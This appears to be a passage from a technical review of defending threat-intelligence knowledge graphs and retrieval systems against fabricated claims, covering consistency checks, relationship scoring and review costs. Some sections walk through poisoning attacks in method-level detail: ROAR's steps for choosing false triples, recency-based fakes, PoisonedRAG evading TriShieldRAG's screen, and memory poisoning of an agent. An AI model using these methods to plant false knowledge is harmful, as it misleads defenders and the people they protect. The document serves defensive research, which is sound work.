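Software can resolve a contradiction badly if it assumes that newer evidence is better. The system in *A Tale of Two Graphs* automatically corrects or deletes an existing relationship when newly retrieved evidence contradicts it. This is sensible for fixing extraction errors, but the system could also delete a true claim because of one fake post.

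Preferring recent evidence is often right in security because the facts change. Meng and colleagues found that, with general-purpose models, conflicting reports contributed to failures in 25.4% of cases and clashes between old and new evidence did so in 17.5%. Their remedies include grouping the evidence by source, having the model summarise the disagreement, and preferring newer, corroborated evidence unless it is clearly weaker. With all the remedies applied, the two figures fell to 4.2% and 2.6%.

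Those results come from benchmarks and real threat reports, where the newer source is often better. An attacker can present a false claim as the latest news, as KEPo does, and publish a second report to corroborate it.

Meng and colleagues also tested a check for unstable conclusions. It changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the date or the victim's industry, and flags a conclusion if the model's answer changes. This might expose a model that accepts a false update only because of its date. It could also flag a true update, since the date matters when the question is whether a patch exists yet.

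When two reports conflict, it helps to ask whether the fact could have changed between them. Larkspur may gain a new tool next month, so an old report and a new one could both be right. But PostRoom 7.3 is a fixed set of files that either contains the flaw or doesn't. If an earlier advisory listed it as vulnerable, a later claim that it is safe can be true only if the advisory was wrong. The maker would normally publish that correction, so one that appears only on somebody else's blog deserves suspicion.

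Sometimes a conflict disappears on closer reading. In 2021, the Hafnium group attacked Microsoft Exchange email servers. Meng and colleagues describe how some advisories presented the patches as a full remedy, while others warned that web shells, scripts that give an intruder remote control, remained after patching. A patch can close a flaw without removing what an intruder has already installed. A triple such as "patch mitigates Hafnium attack" omits this distinction, so the analyst needs the original sentences.

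### Against outside records

The PostRoom post finally fails the consistency check when the team compares it with the maker's advisory, which lists version 7.3 as affected and 7.4 as the first fixed version. The analyst should find the advisory through the maker's known web address, because a link in the post could lead to a copy that the attacker has edited. If the maker publishes its advisories in the machine-readable CSAF format, software can compare the version numbers automatically.

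Different claims need different records:

| Claim | Where to look | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| PostRoom 7.3 removes the flaw | Maker's advisory, or a test on an isolated server | The advisory lists 7.3 as affected, or the attack still works on it |
| CVE-2026-0000 is a flaw in PostRoom | CVE record | The record names a different product |
| A particular file is Larkspur | A sample of the file | Analysis shows that it is a different program |
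| Larkspur uses PowerShell | Several samples of the malware | None of them contains or runs PowerShell commands |

The last row is the weakest evidence, because malware may use a tool only under certain conditions. A missing record is also weak evidence, because a CVE number may not have a full public entry yet, or the product's maker may not have finished investigating.

Records can also share a source. For example, a vulnerability database may copy its list of affected versions from the product's maker. A laboratory test is more independent, but it requires a working attack and someone who can run it safely.

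In the Oracle Poisoning experiments, most agents stopped accepting a fake function as real once they could search the source code. But this kind of check needs evidence from outside the graph. If an agent looks up PostRoom's advisory in the graph, it may find a false summary that the attacker planted there.

### What matching features hide

The PostRoom post passed the document and schema checks because those checks measured only features that the true claim and the false one shared. Fahim and Hossain proved a general version of this point in November 2026.

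Fahim and Hossain built Mirage, a program that generates artificial threat-intelligence graphs by simulating an attack. A language model chooses the attacker's moves, and fixed rules determine whether they succeed. The program adds a relationship only when a simulated event causes it, and in this sense the graphs are coherent. They wanted to know which tests could detect this coherence.

Suppose a checker reads a list of features from a graph, such as the number of connections and the mix of relationship types, and calculates a score from them. Write ψ(G) for the features of graph G and *f* for the calculation, so the score is V(G) = *f*(ψ(G)). Now suppose that a second program produces incoherent graphs G₀ whose features have exactly the same distribution. Theorem 1 states that the scores then have the same distribution too. For any score *s*:

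P(V(G) ≤ s) = P(f(ψ(G)) ≤ s) = P(f(ψ(G₀)) ≤ s) = P(V(G₀) ≤ s)

The first and last steps follow from the definition of the score. The middle step holds because ψ(G) and ψ(G₀) have the same distribution, so the same calculation gives scores with the same distribution. Whatever pass mark the team sets, coherent and incoherent graphs therefore pass equally often.

If a checker only counts entities and relationships, someone can reconnect everything at random without changing the score, as long as both counts stay the same, even though the graph no longer makes sense.

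Fahim and Hossain illustrated the theorem by running standard tests on random graphs as well as Mirage's graphs:

- A classifier that used nine structural features could perfectly distinguish Mirage's graphs from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It could also perfectly distinguish random graphs from ATT&CK, so the result says nothing about how realistic Mirage is.
- A model trained on Mirage's graphs had to predict missing relationships among entities it had never seen. It scored 0.036 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.029. A model trained on random graphs scored 0.095.
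- Adding Mirage's graphs to real training data improved one prediction model. Adding the same amount of random data helped about as much.

The theorem is sound, but these random graphs don't fully meet its condition. A statistical test on the same nine features could distinguish Mirage's graphs from random ones of the same size, so the features didn't match exactly. The experiments show that several popular tests reward the wrong thing, but they don't rule out that a calculation based on those features could work.

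The same reasoning limits a check even when the match is imperfect. Suppose the probability of any set of feature values is at most five percentage points higher among coherent graphs than among incoherent ones. A check that passes 95% of the coherent graphs must then pass at least 90% of the incoherent ones.

Fahim and Hossain wrote about coherence, but we can infer fairly directly that the theorem also applies to fabricated claims if "true" replaces "coherent". If an attacker's fakes match true claims in every feature that a check uses, the check can't separate them, however sophisticated its calculation. The blog post would have the same entity types, relationship, date format and style whether it named version 7.3 or 7.4. To tell the two claims apart, the check has to use information that depends on which version really contains the flaw.

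The other checks still have some use, because many attackers won't match every feature and some features take a lot of work to match. An attacker can copy the format of an advisory in seconds, but needs several convincing sources to imitate agreement in the graph.

A language model with general knowledge can check more than structure, so it may catch some fakes that a schema can't. Two such models rated the graphs in Fahim and Hossain's study, and the files with invented techniques like "gravitational flux exchange" got the lowest possible score for realism. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the stricter model gave the lowest score to every file produced by the same method. General knowledge wouldn't help with PostRoom, since both version numbers are plausible.

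### Finding evidence in time

Teams most need outside evidence on the day a new flaw is announced, which is also when it is hardest to find. The maker may not have published an advisory, other researchers haven't tested the claim, and there may be no shared malware sample. KGV's paragraph graph cut its response time from 0.12 to 0.056 seconds, but faster software doesn't solve this problem, because a maker may need days to confirm which versions are affected.

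The team can gather some evidence itself by searching its network logs for the behaviour the report describes, asking the maker, or trying the attack on a test server. Each method has limits. Clean logs may only mean that the attackers haven't reached this company, and a responsible researcher may withhold the details needed to reproduce an attack until a patch is available.

A consistency checker should keep "no evidence found" separate from "contradicted", and record where and when it searched. It can then search again at set intervals. It remains an open problem how long to wait between searches and how long to hold a claim that nobody can yet confirm. Both depend on how quickly independent evidence usually appears for each kind of claim. A team could estimate this from its archive by measuring the time between the first report of each past threat and the first advisory, sample or test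 that confirmed or refuted it.

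## Scoring relationships with graph neural networks

While a team waits for an advisory or a malware sample, it can at least check how well a new claim fits the rest of its graph. A relationship score estimates how credible a single triple is, regardless of who asserted it. Graph neural networks seem well suited to calculating this score because they represent each entity by its connections.

### Message passing

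A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each entity and updates every list using those of its neighbours. Mitra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations*, divide each round into two steps:

message to an entity = AGGREGATE(its neighbours' representations)

new representation = UPDATE(old representation, message)

Suppose a graph has three entities in a row. Operation Lantern uses the malware GreyFinch, and GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN. To keep the arithmetic short, each entity has one number instead of a list. AGGREGATE averages the neighbours' numbers, and UPDATE averages that average with the entity's own number.

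| Entity | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Lantern | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| GreyFinch | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AcmeVPN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, GreyFinch receives 4, the average of 8 and 0, and averages it with its own 0 to get 2. AcmeVPN stays at 0 because its only neighbour started at 0. In the second round, AcmeVPN receives GreyFinch's 2 and moves to 1, so information about Operation Lantern has travelled two steps.

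Real networks use much longer lists and learn during training how to combine them. The networks differ mainly in how they weight the neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses fixed weights based on how many connections each entity has, while a graph attention network learns which neighbours matter most. A relational GCN learns separate weights for each type of relationship, so "uses" and "mitigates" have different effects.

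AcmeVPN's number would have stayed at 0 if the graph had not already contained "GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN". If that is the claim under review, it is being used as evidence for itself. A scorer should therefore hide the claim under review before calculating the representations.

### From representations to a score

A scoring function then combines the representations of the subject, the relationship and the object. TransE, a widely used method from 2013, treats a relationship as a shift from the subject to the object:

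distance = ‖subject + relationship − object‖

A short distance means a good fit. If GreyFinch is at (1, 2), "uses" is (3, 1) and PowerShell is at (4, 3), the distance for "GreyFinch uses PowerShell" is 0. If AcmeVPN is at (4, 7), the distance for "GreyFinch uses AcmeVPN" is 4. Direction matters too, since "PowerShell uses GreyFinch" has a distance of 6.3.

TransE learns one embedding for each entity and relationship without message passing, adjusting the embeddings until true triples have short distances and false ones have long distances. Some systems instead use a graph neural network to compute the embeddings. Both approaches usually need false triples to train on, which researchers tend to make by replacing one entity in a true triple with a random one.

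### Repairing damaged graphs

Dasgupta and colleagues applied this idea to threat intelligence in 2021, using graphs that their group's pipeline had extracted from malware reports. They represent a graph as a three-dimensional array with a row and a column for every entity and a layer for every relationship:

K(i, j, k) = 1 if entity i has relationship k to entity j, and 0 otherwise

If "SolarWinds hack" is entity 3, "clicks an icon" is entity 7 and "uses" is relationship 2, the false triple from the SolarWinds example sets K(3, 7, 2) to 1. The model's output is an array K′ of the same size, with a score between 0 and 1 in every cell. Training compares K′ with a corrected array T, one entity at a time:

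loss = Σ L( T(i, :, :), K′(i, :, :) )

The sum covers all entities, and L measures how far the scores for entity *i* are from the correct values.

Dasgupta and colleagues built the corrected graphs in two ways. For some, they took a graph they considered correct and replaced 15% of its entities and relationships with random ones. "Pegasus uses Android OS" might become "Pegasus uses Windows" or "Pegasus hasVulnerability Android OS". They used the damaged graph as the input and the original as the target.

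For others, they use a newer report to correct an older graph. Their example is Dark Caracal, which uses another piece of malware called xRAT. When a new report on xRAT arrives, the algorithm replaces all the older triples that have xRAT as their subject with the new report's triples about it, and leaves the triples about Dark Caracal unchanged. They use the same procedure to correct graphs built from fake reports.

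The model trained on 80% of the graphs. In testing, it reached a precision of 0.986, a recall of 0.964 and an F1 of 0.975. For a given pair of entities, the relationship it scored highest was correct 98% of the time. The paper leaves out accuracy because it exceeded 99% in every setting. Most pairs of entities have no relationship, so a model can be right nearly every time by predicting none.

Dasgupta and colleagues warn against reading much into these scores, which they attribute to the small number of training graphs and to random replacements, some of which were obvious. If the replacements affected 15% of triples, a program that returned the damaged graph unchanged would already have a precision and recall of about 0.85. The model identified some trivial fakes, but Dasgupta and colleagues place "fake but plausible" intelligence outside the paper's scope and leave realistic fakes to future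 work.

### A graph network without messages

Dasgupta and colleagues call their model a graph convolutional network, but the layers they list don't pass messages. The model looks up an embedding for each of the two entities, adds the embeddings together and puts the sum through three ordinary ("dense") layers:

scores = sigmoid( D₃( D₂( D₁( subject + object ) ) ) )

The sigmoid function turns each output into a number between 0 and 1. The remaining layers apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples. None of these steps uses an entity's neighbours. The paper also mentions convolutions over parts of the array, but none of its eight listed layers performs one. Unless the code did something the description omits, the model is closer to TransE than to a graph neural network. An entity's neighbours influence its embedding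 only during training, when a single embedding is fitted to all the entity's triples.

Adding the two embeddings also loses the direction of the relationship, because the sum is the same in either order. "Dark Caracal uses xRAT" and "xRAT uses Dark Caracal" therefore get the same score. The ontology's rules can determine the direction of "hasVulnerability", but not of "uses" in this example, because the paper treats both entities as malware.

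New malware is a bigger problem for a security team because the model has embeddings only for the entities it was trained on. It can't score a claim about GreyFinch until the team adds the name and retrains. If the only report on GreyFinch is fake, training will fit the new embedding to that report.

The paper prints one full set of scores, for the relationship between Pegasus and iOS:

| Relationship | Score |
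|---|---|
| uses | 0.82 |
| mitigates | 0.54 |
| modifies | 0.51 |
| hasVulnerability | 0.36 |
| hasProduct | 0.31 |

Dasgupta and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring relationship, provided it passes a threshold of 0.5. This gives "Pegasus uses iOS", which matches their label. But they designed the last layer to score each relationship separately, so that more than one could be true. If a team applied the threshold to each score, the graph would also accept "Pegasus mitigates iOS" and "Pegasus modifies iOS". Spyware doesn't mitigate an operating system, so a score of 0.54 can't mean a 54% chance of being true. Keeping only the top-scoring relationship hides this problem, but would also discard a second true relationship between the same two entities.

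### When the latest report wins

Dasgupta and colleagues wanted both outdated and false claims to score low. They trained the model on newer reports describing how Pegasus got into iPhones through iMessage. Scores for claims about iOS rose, and some relationships from an older report fell below 0.5 and dropped out of the graph. But a claim about an earlier version of Pegasus may still be true of that version, and someone investigating an old infection would need it. It would be better to store the date with each claim and leave age out of the credibility score.

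Favouring recent claims also helps an attacker who posts last. Suppose the graph contains the first two triples below, both true, and a fake report supplies the third:

```
Operation Lantern   uses   GreyFinch
GreyFinch           uses   PowerShell
GreyFinch           uses   AcmeVPN      (fake report)
```

If the team treats the fake report as an update, the algorithm deletes the PowerShell triple and adds the AcmeVPN triple. The model then learns to score the false triple as 1 and the true one as 0, even though the fake report never mentioned PowerShell. The attacker only has to publish after everyone else, whereas GRAGPoison needed invented dates to make a false claim look current.

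Dasgupta and colleagues recognise that the algorithm can remove correct claims and expect later reports to restore them, but an attacker can also publish again. The number of reports may also have mattered in the Pegasus example, since five reports in the training set came from news coverage of the new version.

### Errors that resemble the truth

Most later research on finding errors uses general graphs instead of threat intelligence graphs. Researchers take a graph such as Freebase, which covers people, films and places, and add false triples. A model then ranks every triple by credibility, and the researchers count how many of the lowest-ranked ones are false.

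Random replacements produce errors that are too easy to detect. *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a random error, that Isaac Newton's nationality was Google, with a more typical one, that Bruce Lee was born in China (he was born in San Francisco's Chinatown).

Their method, CAGED, is contrastive, which means that it learns by comparing two views of the same thing. It treats each triple as a node and builds two graphs, one based on shared subjects and the other on shared objects. A true triple should get a similar representation in both. CAGED combines this similarity with the TransE distance:

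confidence = sigmoid( similarity − λ × distance )

Here λ sets the balance between the two. CAGED also ignores neighbours whose attention weight falls below a threshold, so one false triple does less damage to the representations of others.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on part of NELL, a graph that software built from the web and in which about 26% of triples are wrong. They added 5% false triples to this part and looked at the lowest-ranked 5%:

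| Method | Share of the lowest-ranked 5% that was false |
|---|---|
| TransE | 38.3% |
| CAGED with a relational GCN | 41.4% |
| CKRL | 45.0% |
| KGTtm | 48.1% |
| CAGED | 51.6% |

The relational GCN did only slightly better than TransE, even though it uses message passing. Zhang and colleagues explain that the GCN treats every triple as correct, so it may fit the false ones as well as the true ones.

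Confidence-aware methods such as CKRL and KGTtm estimate how trustworthy each triple is. *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph* (2018) introduced KGTtm, which combines the meaning of a triple with evidence from the wider graph into a score from 0 to 1. More recent methods learn from triples that already have a confidence value. *Spectral Initialization and Scheduled Graph Smoothness for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) builds on a model that predicts a probability distribution over 101 possible confidence values and takes the average. Such a model needs reliable training values. If a security team used source trust scores, the model would also learn the errors in those scores.

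Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, measured how much depends on the type of error. They added 5% false triples of one type at a time to a version of Freebase:

| Method | Random errors | Similar errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% |
| KGTtm | 73.0% | 31.8% | 12.8% |
| CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
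| CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% |

To create similar errors, they replaced an entity with one that had a similar description and appeared in other triples with the same relationship. A real example from Freebase lists the comedian George Lopez's profession as disc jockey. To create adversarial errors, they trained TransE on part of the graph and picked replacements from the ten entities it ranked highest, so the false triples already scored well under a graph model.

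At these rates, if a security graph had 100,000 triples, 5,000 of them false, an analyst who reviewed CAGED's 5,000 lowest-ranked triples would find 3,790 of the false ones if they were random errors, but only 630 if they were adversarial. A competent attacker's claims would probably be closer to the adversarial errors.

Liu and colleagues' CCA method also uses text. It hides one entity in a triple and predicts it, first from written descriptions and then from neighbouring triples. The descriptions helped more than any other part of the method, but for new malware the only description may come from the fake report.

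### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems add language models. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a GCN with four fine-tuned copies of Llama 2. Each copy is given the incoming or outgoing links of one entity, without the triple under review. If their answers differ, the copies discuss the triple for up to three rounds and then vote.

About 30% of the triples in this test were false, made with replacements chosen for their similarity to the original. MAKGED was right 77.5% of the time on Freebase and 82.8% on WordNet, a database of word meanings. Accepting every triple would have been right about 70% of the time. CAGED was right 60.9% and 65.4% of the time, but its developers designed it to rank triples, not give yes-or-no answers.

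Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, had a language model turn each triple into a sentence, then trained a classifier on both the triples and the sentences. The classifier was right 88.6% to 91.5% of the time, but the false triples were again random. One that linked the film *The Grudge* to Buenos Aires as a release region scored 0.9998, even though the generated sentence was about a song. Cui warns that the score is not a calibrated probability that a claim is true.

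If false triples were rare, most warnings would be wrong, as with detectors of machine-written text. If 1% of triples were false and the classifier correctly labeled 90% of both true and false triples, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

### Names the model has never seen

Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, tested claims about entities that were absent from the training data. Half the claims were made false by replacing one entity with another of the same type. TransE and two similar models were right 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. On a Freebase test with entities that were in the training data, they were right 61% to 67% of the time.

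The paper's own system, SHARP, is a language model agent that plans an investigation, checks definitions and connections in the graph, and searches Wikipedia and the web. It was right 93.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 80.5% without the outside searches and to 83.7% without the graph tools. Language models that answered directly from their training scored between 74% and 78%.

SHARP's advantage would probably be smaller on the day a new threat appears. The test used entities from Wikidata, many of which have Wikipedia articles, whereas a search for GreyFinch might return only the attacker's posts. SHARP's evidence also needs checking even when the verdict is right, because in an audit of 100 correct verdicts, the evidence supported the verdict in 84. Ma and colleagues recommend sending a claim to a person when the evidence conflicts or is insufficient, instead of letting the agent change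 the graph.

Message passing can in principle handle a new entity because it calculates a representation from the entity's neighbours. But a new entity's first neighbours all come from the first report about it, so if that report is fake, the network has only the attacker's claims to use.

### ROAR and its countermeasures

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, attacked a threat-hunting system that relied on embeddings. Its graph held 178,000 entities and 996,000 triples from CVE reports, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and the US National Vulnerability Database. The system could answer multi-step questions, such as how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox (a set of Linux tools) and launches denial-of-service attacks. It turned each question into an embedding and returned the entities with the closest embeddings. Before the attack, the correct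 answer was among its top five at least 99% of the time.

The attack, called ROAR, has four steps:

1. The attacker builds a partial copy of the graph from public sources and trains a similar model on it.
2. The attacker calculates how the embeddings near the target would have to change for a chosen wrong answer to rank highly.
3. A search finds the false triples that would come closest to causing that change.
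4. The attacker releases those triples into the sources that feed the graph.

A false triple qualifies only if the graph already contains the same relationship between entities of the same two types, so it would also pass most schema checks.

Xi and colleagues targeted questions about flaws in Google Chrome. The false triples raised the share of questions with the attacker's answer in the top five from 5% to 55%. For questions about how to mitigate the flaws, it rose from 4% to 59%. On unrelated questions, the share with a correct answer in the top five fell by no more than two percentage points, so the security team would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

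The attacker needed to know a lot about the graph. In these tests the attacker's copy contained 70% of the real graph's triples, and the attack weakened sharply when the overlap fell below half. It also weakened when the attacker trained a different kind of model; for the Chrome flaws, the rise was then 14 points instead of 50. The researchers inserted the false triples directly into the graph, whereas an outside attacker would have to write reports from which the pipeline extracted exactly those triples.

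Xi and colleagues also tested attacks that mislead the analyst. Malware can display extra behaviour so that an analyst investigating it includes a false clue in the question. Combining false clues with false triples raised the success rates to 71% and 72%.

One of the two countermeasures they tested removed the triples that fitted their surroundings worst. Raising the share removed from 10% to 30% lowered the success of the false triples on the Chrome questions by 23 points. But the share of unrelated vulnerability questions with a correct answer in the top five fell from 100% without filtering to 93% with 10% removed and 72% with 30% removed.

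At 30%, the filter deletes almost 300,000 triples, while the combined attack needed only 50 to 100 false ones to nearly reach its best results. The filter is this wasteful partly because it measures fit with the same formula the attacker used to choose the false triples.

The other countermeasure added questions with false clues to the training data, paired with their correct answers. This helped when the attacker wanted one particular answer, especially if training used more false clues than the attack did. It helped much less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. It also gave no protection against false triples on their own, because it only prepared the model for misleading questions.

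Later attacks needed fewer changes. In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose a single triple to add or delete for each prediction they wanted to disrupt. In most tests on two general graphs, this worked better than earlier attacks that also had no access to the attacked model's internals.

Other researchers later studied systems in which a language model reads the graph, as in GRAGPoison and KEPo. *RAG Safety* (2025) noted that most work on poisoned knowledge graphs had targeted embedding models and called for tests on these newer systems. ROAR's success rates therefore describe an older kind of question-answering system, but a team that scores triples by their embeddings still relies on the measure of fit that ROAR exploited.

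### When the attacker supplies the neighbours

An attacker can change an entity's representation more easily when the graph holds little information about it. Suppose a network averages an entity's neighbours and the attacker adds four false ones. The false neighbours make up 80% of the average if the entity had one genuine neighbour, but only 9% if it had forty. The scores are therefore easiest to manipulate for new malware, which has few genuine neighbours in the graph.

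CAGED's threshold might block one false neighbour that doesn't fit, but four that support one another could all pass. Hiding the claim under review doesn't solve this either, because the rest of a fake report's triples would remain. MAKGED leaves out the disputed triple, and SHARP also removes its inverse and any restatement under another name.

A team that records the source of every triple could calculate each score twice, once with the whole graph and once without anything from the source that made the claim. A large drop would show that the score had relied on other triples from the same source. An attacker with several blogs could still evade this check unless the team recognised the blogs as one source. The papers above don't test the idea.

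### Training on realistic fakes

*A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) identifies the shortage of reliably labelled errors as the main difficulty in this field. A security team could create labelled errors by slightly changing true claims. For example, it could replace the first fixed version of a product with the previous version, or swap a tool that some malware uses for one that similar malware uses.

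The team would have to check that each altered claim is false. Ma and colleagues checked theirs by hand and removed any that evidence could support. This works for version numbers, but often not for tools and techniques, because a triple missing from the graph may still be true. The team would so have the fewest reliable examples for the kind of claim that GRAGPoison fakes.

A model can also learn to recognise how a team makes its fakes instead of what makes a claim false. If every altered version number is one step too low, the model may learn to mark lower version numbers as false. To check for this, the team can train the model on fakes made one way and test it on fakes made another way.

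## Combining the checks and testing the result

By this point a claim may have a source trust score, a novelty measure, several consistency results and a relationship score. The team still needs a rule for using these to decide whether to accept the claim, hold it for review or reject it. The team also needs to test that rule, because checks that work well alone can fail together or interfere with each other.

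### Most held claims are true

Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in a month and 50 of them are fabricated. A check with 90% recall and a 5% false-hold rate holds 45 of the fabricated claims, but also about 498 of the 9,950 true ones. Only about 8% of the held claims are fabricated. If each review takes ten minutes, analysts spend about 90 hours reviewing held claims to find those 45.

Ignoring how rare the fakes are is called the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that intrusion detection needs a low false alarm rate as well as high recall. Erbacher adds that people still don't have a clear idea of how low that rate must be. In the example, catching all 50 fakes would raise the share of held claims that are fake only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-hold rate to 0.5% would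 raise it to 47%.

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many fakes. About a quarter of the points in the KGV test were false, and by the earlier estimate about 93% of the points KGV rejected were false. With the same error rates but only 50 fakes in 10,000 claims, only about 16% of the rejected claims would be false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when a test set contains too many examples of the rare class. It recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work false positives create.

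*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They still preferred having analysts sift through alarms to missing a real attack. That makes sense when a false alarm takes up only an analyst's time, but holding a true warning for review also delays it.

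### What a delay costs

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts the cost of detection as the cost of running the detector plus the damage from attacks it misses. For threat intelligence, the team also has to count the harm from delaying or losing a true claim. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fabricated, and reviewers always reach the right answer, the expected costs are:

accept: p × F

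hold: r + (1 − p) × D

reject: (1 − p) × M

Here F is the harm from acting on a fake, *r* is the cost of a review, D is the harm from delaying a true claim and M is the harm from discarding one. The team picks the cheapest option. With invented costs, and a review cost of 1, two claims get very different thresholds:

| Claim | F | D | M | Hold above | Reject above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostRoom 7.3 is safe | 100 | 4 | 20 | 5% | 94% |
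| This server is attacking customers now | 10 | 50 | 200 | 85% | 99% |

If the company wrongly believes that PostRoom 7.3 is safe, its mail server stays exposed, while waiting does little harm because the company can install 7.4 anyway. Blocking a harmless address for a day is a nuisance, but ignoring a real attack could be disastrous, so the team should block the address even if the warning is more likely false than true, and review it afterwards.

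The delay also depends on the length of the queue. An analyst who reviews 24 claims a day gets through 480 in a month of 20 working days. The check in the example holds about 543 claims a month, so the backlog grows by about 60 each month.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities keeps growing, which adds to the review workload even if attackers do nothing new. If 20,000 claims arrived in a month and 50 were fabricated, the same check would hold about 1,040 claims, of which only about 4% would be fabricated. The team would need twice as many reviewers or half the false-hold rate just to be no further behind than before.

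An attacker can also fill the queue on purpose. A language model can write 480 obvious fakes very quickly, but reviewing them would take the analyst a month and delay real warnings. The team should therefore sort the queue by how much harm a delay would cause, not by arrival time, and limit each source's share of it. Claims about products the company doesn't use can go to the back.

### Adding up the evidence

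These thresholds need a value for *p*, and a team can estimate it with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how common it is among fabricated claims divided by how common it is among true ones. The team starts from the base rate, expressed as odds, and multiplies by the ratio for each signal:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

With 50 fakes in 10,000 claims, the starting odds are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The next table applies the method to the blog post about PostRoom 7.3, again with invented rates:

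| Evidence | Among fabricated claims | Among true claims | Ratio | Probability of fabrication afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.5% |
| The team doesn't know the author | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.5% |
| The claim connects familiar names in a new way | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2.9% |
| The claim contradicts another in the graph | 40% | 2% | 20 | 38% |
| The claim contradicts the maker's advisory | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 99% |

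The team would accept the post after the first two signals, hold it after the third and reject it after the fourth. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a program can add up one score per signal.

A clean result can also be weak evidence that a claim is true. If 60% of fabricated claims and 98% of true claims don't contradict the graph, passing that check has a ratio of 0.61, which lowers the odds that a claim is fabricated by about 39%. If the maker hasn't published an advisory, the team should use a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

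### When one attacker supplies several signals

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among true claims and among fabricated ones. An attacker can break that condition by publishing several supporting posts, which repeat the claim, raise its AuthRank score and add neighbours in the graph that raise its relationship score.

Suppose each of these three reassuring signals appears with 20% of fabricated claims and 60% of true ones. Each has a ratio of 1/3, so together they seem to divide the odds of fabrication by 27. If the PostRoom post had all three before anyone checked the advisory, the probability that it was fabricated would fall from 38% to 2%, and the team would accept it.

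But suppose the three signals always appear together on fakes because the same attackers produce all of them. Then 20% of fabricated claims have all three, not the 0.8% that independence would imply. If the signals are independent among true claims, 22% of those have all three. The correct ratio is 0.20 / 0.216 = 0.93, which lowers the post's probability of being fabricated only from 38% to 36%. If every attacker learned to produce all three signals, the combination would be nearly five times as common among fakes as among true claims. A rule that still counted the signals as three separate reassurances would then lower the estimated probability of fabrication when it should raise it.

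Copied sources cause a similar error. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five websites list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sites copy from a third, which lists three of the employers wrongly. A majority vote among all five sites gets three employers wrong, whereas a vote without the two copies gets four right and ties on the other. The paper's method treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because independent sites rarely make the same ones, and gives less weight to a site that has probably copied.

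Looking for shared mistakes works poorly against a deliberate lie. Suppose two fake blogs share 49 true claims and one false one. The paper's formulas can be applied with an accuracy of 0.98 for each blog, ten possible false answers to each question, even starting odds of copying, and a copier that copies 80% of its claims. If the disputed claim is already marked false, the probability of copying comes out at 99.9%. If it is marked true, the probability is 69%, the same as for two equally accurate honest publishers who agree on 50 facts. The method therefore helps identify the fake blogs only after the lie has been detected some other way. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) similarly notes that looking for shared mistakes becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good source.

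Defences can also depend on the same evidence without their designers noticing. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) screens each document, ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. On 100 general-knowledge questions, it cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's planted passages from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of that improvement came from one test in the screening stage, which looked for the exact wording of the question in each passage.

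The researchers then left the question out and gave each passage an ordinary title. All 500 passages got through the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without the defence. The trust ranking placed documents higher when they resembled one another, and the planted passages resembled one another more than the genuine ones did. When the three models gave different answers, the system dropped the least trusted document, which by then was often the genuine one, and queried them again. On a second set of questions, the attack succeeded 85% of the time with the defence and 86% without it, so the extra harm may be specific to the first set.

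Voting among the three models gave no protection because they all read the same documents. Their agreement averaged 0.94 when none of the five retrieved documents was planted and 0.96 when all five were, in which case the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Mohanty and colleagues prefer answering from each document separately and then combining the answers. That stops one persuasive passage from influencing how a model reads the others, but an attacker who plants five documents still gets five votes when the answers are combined.

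A safer rule is to group signals by who could have produced them. All the signals an attacker can create by publishing more posts belong in one group, and the team measures a single ratio for them on claims that show the whole combination. The vendor's advisory, a laboratory test and the team's own network logs can each have a separate ratio, because an attacker would have to falsify each in a different way. A team with too few examples to measure combinations could count only the strongest signal in each group.

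### Trust as a ranking penalty

Some systems accept every claim and use trust only to decide which claims an AI model reads first. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this approach on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops for AI agents. The data were personal conversations, not threat reports.

The agent answered 120 questions, each from a history of about 250 exchanges. For every question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that contained a false answer. One, for example, gave the number of a user's Spotify playlists as 15 when it was 20. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the data and lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

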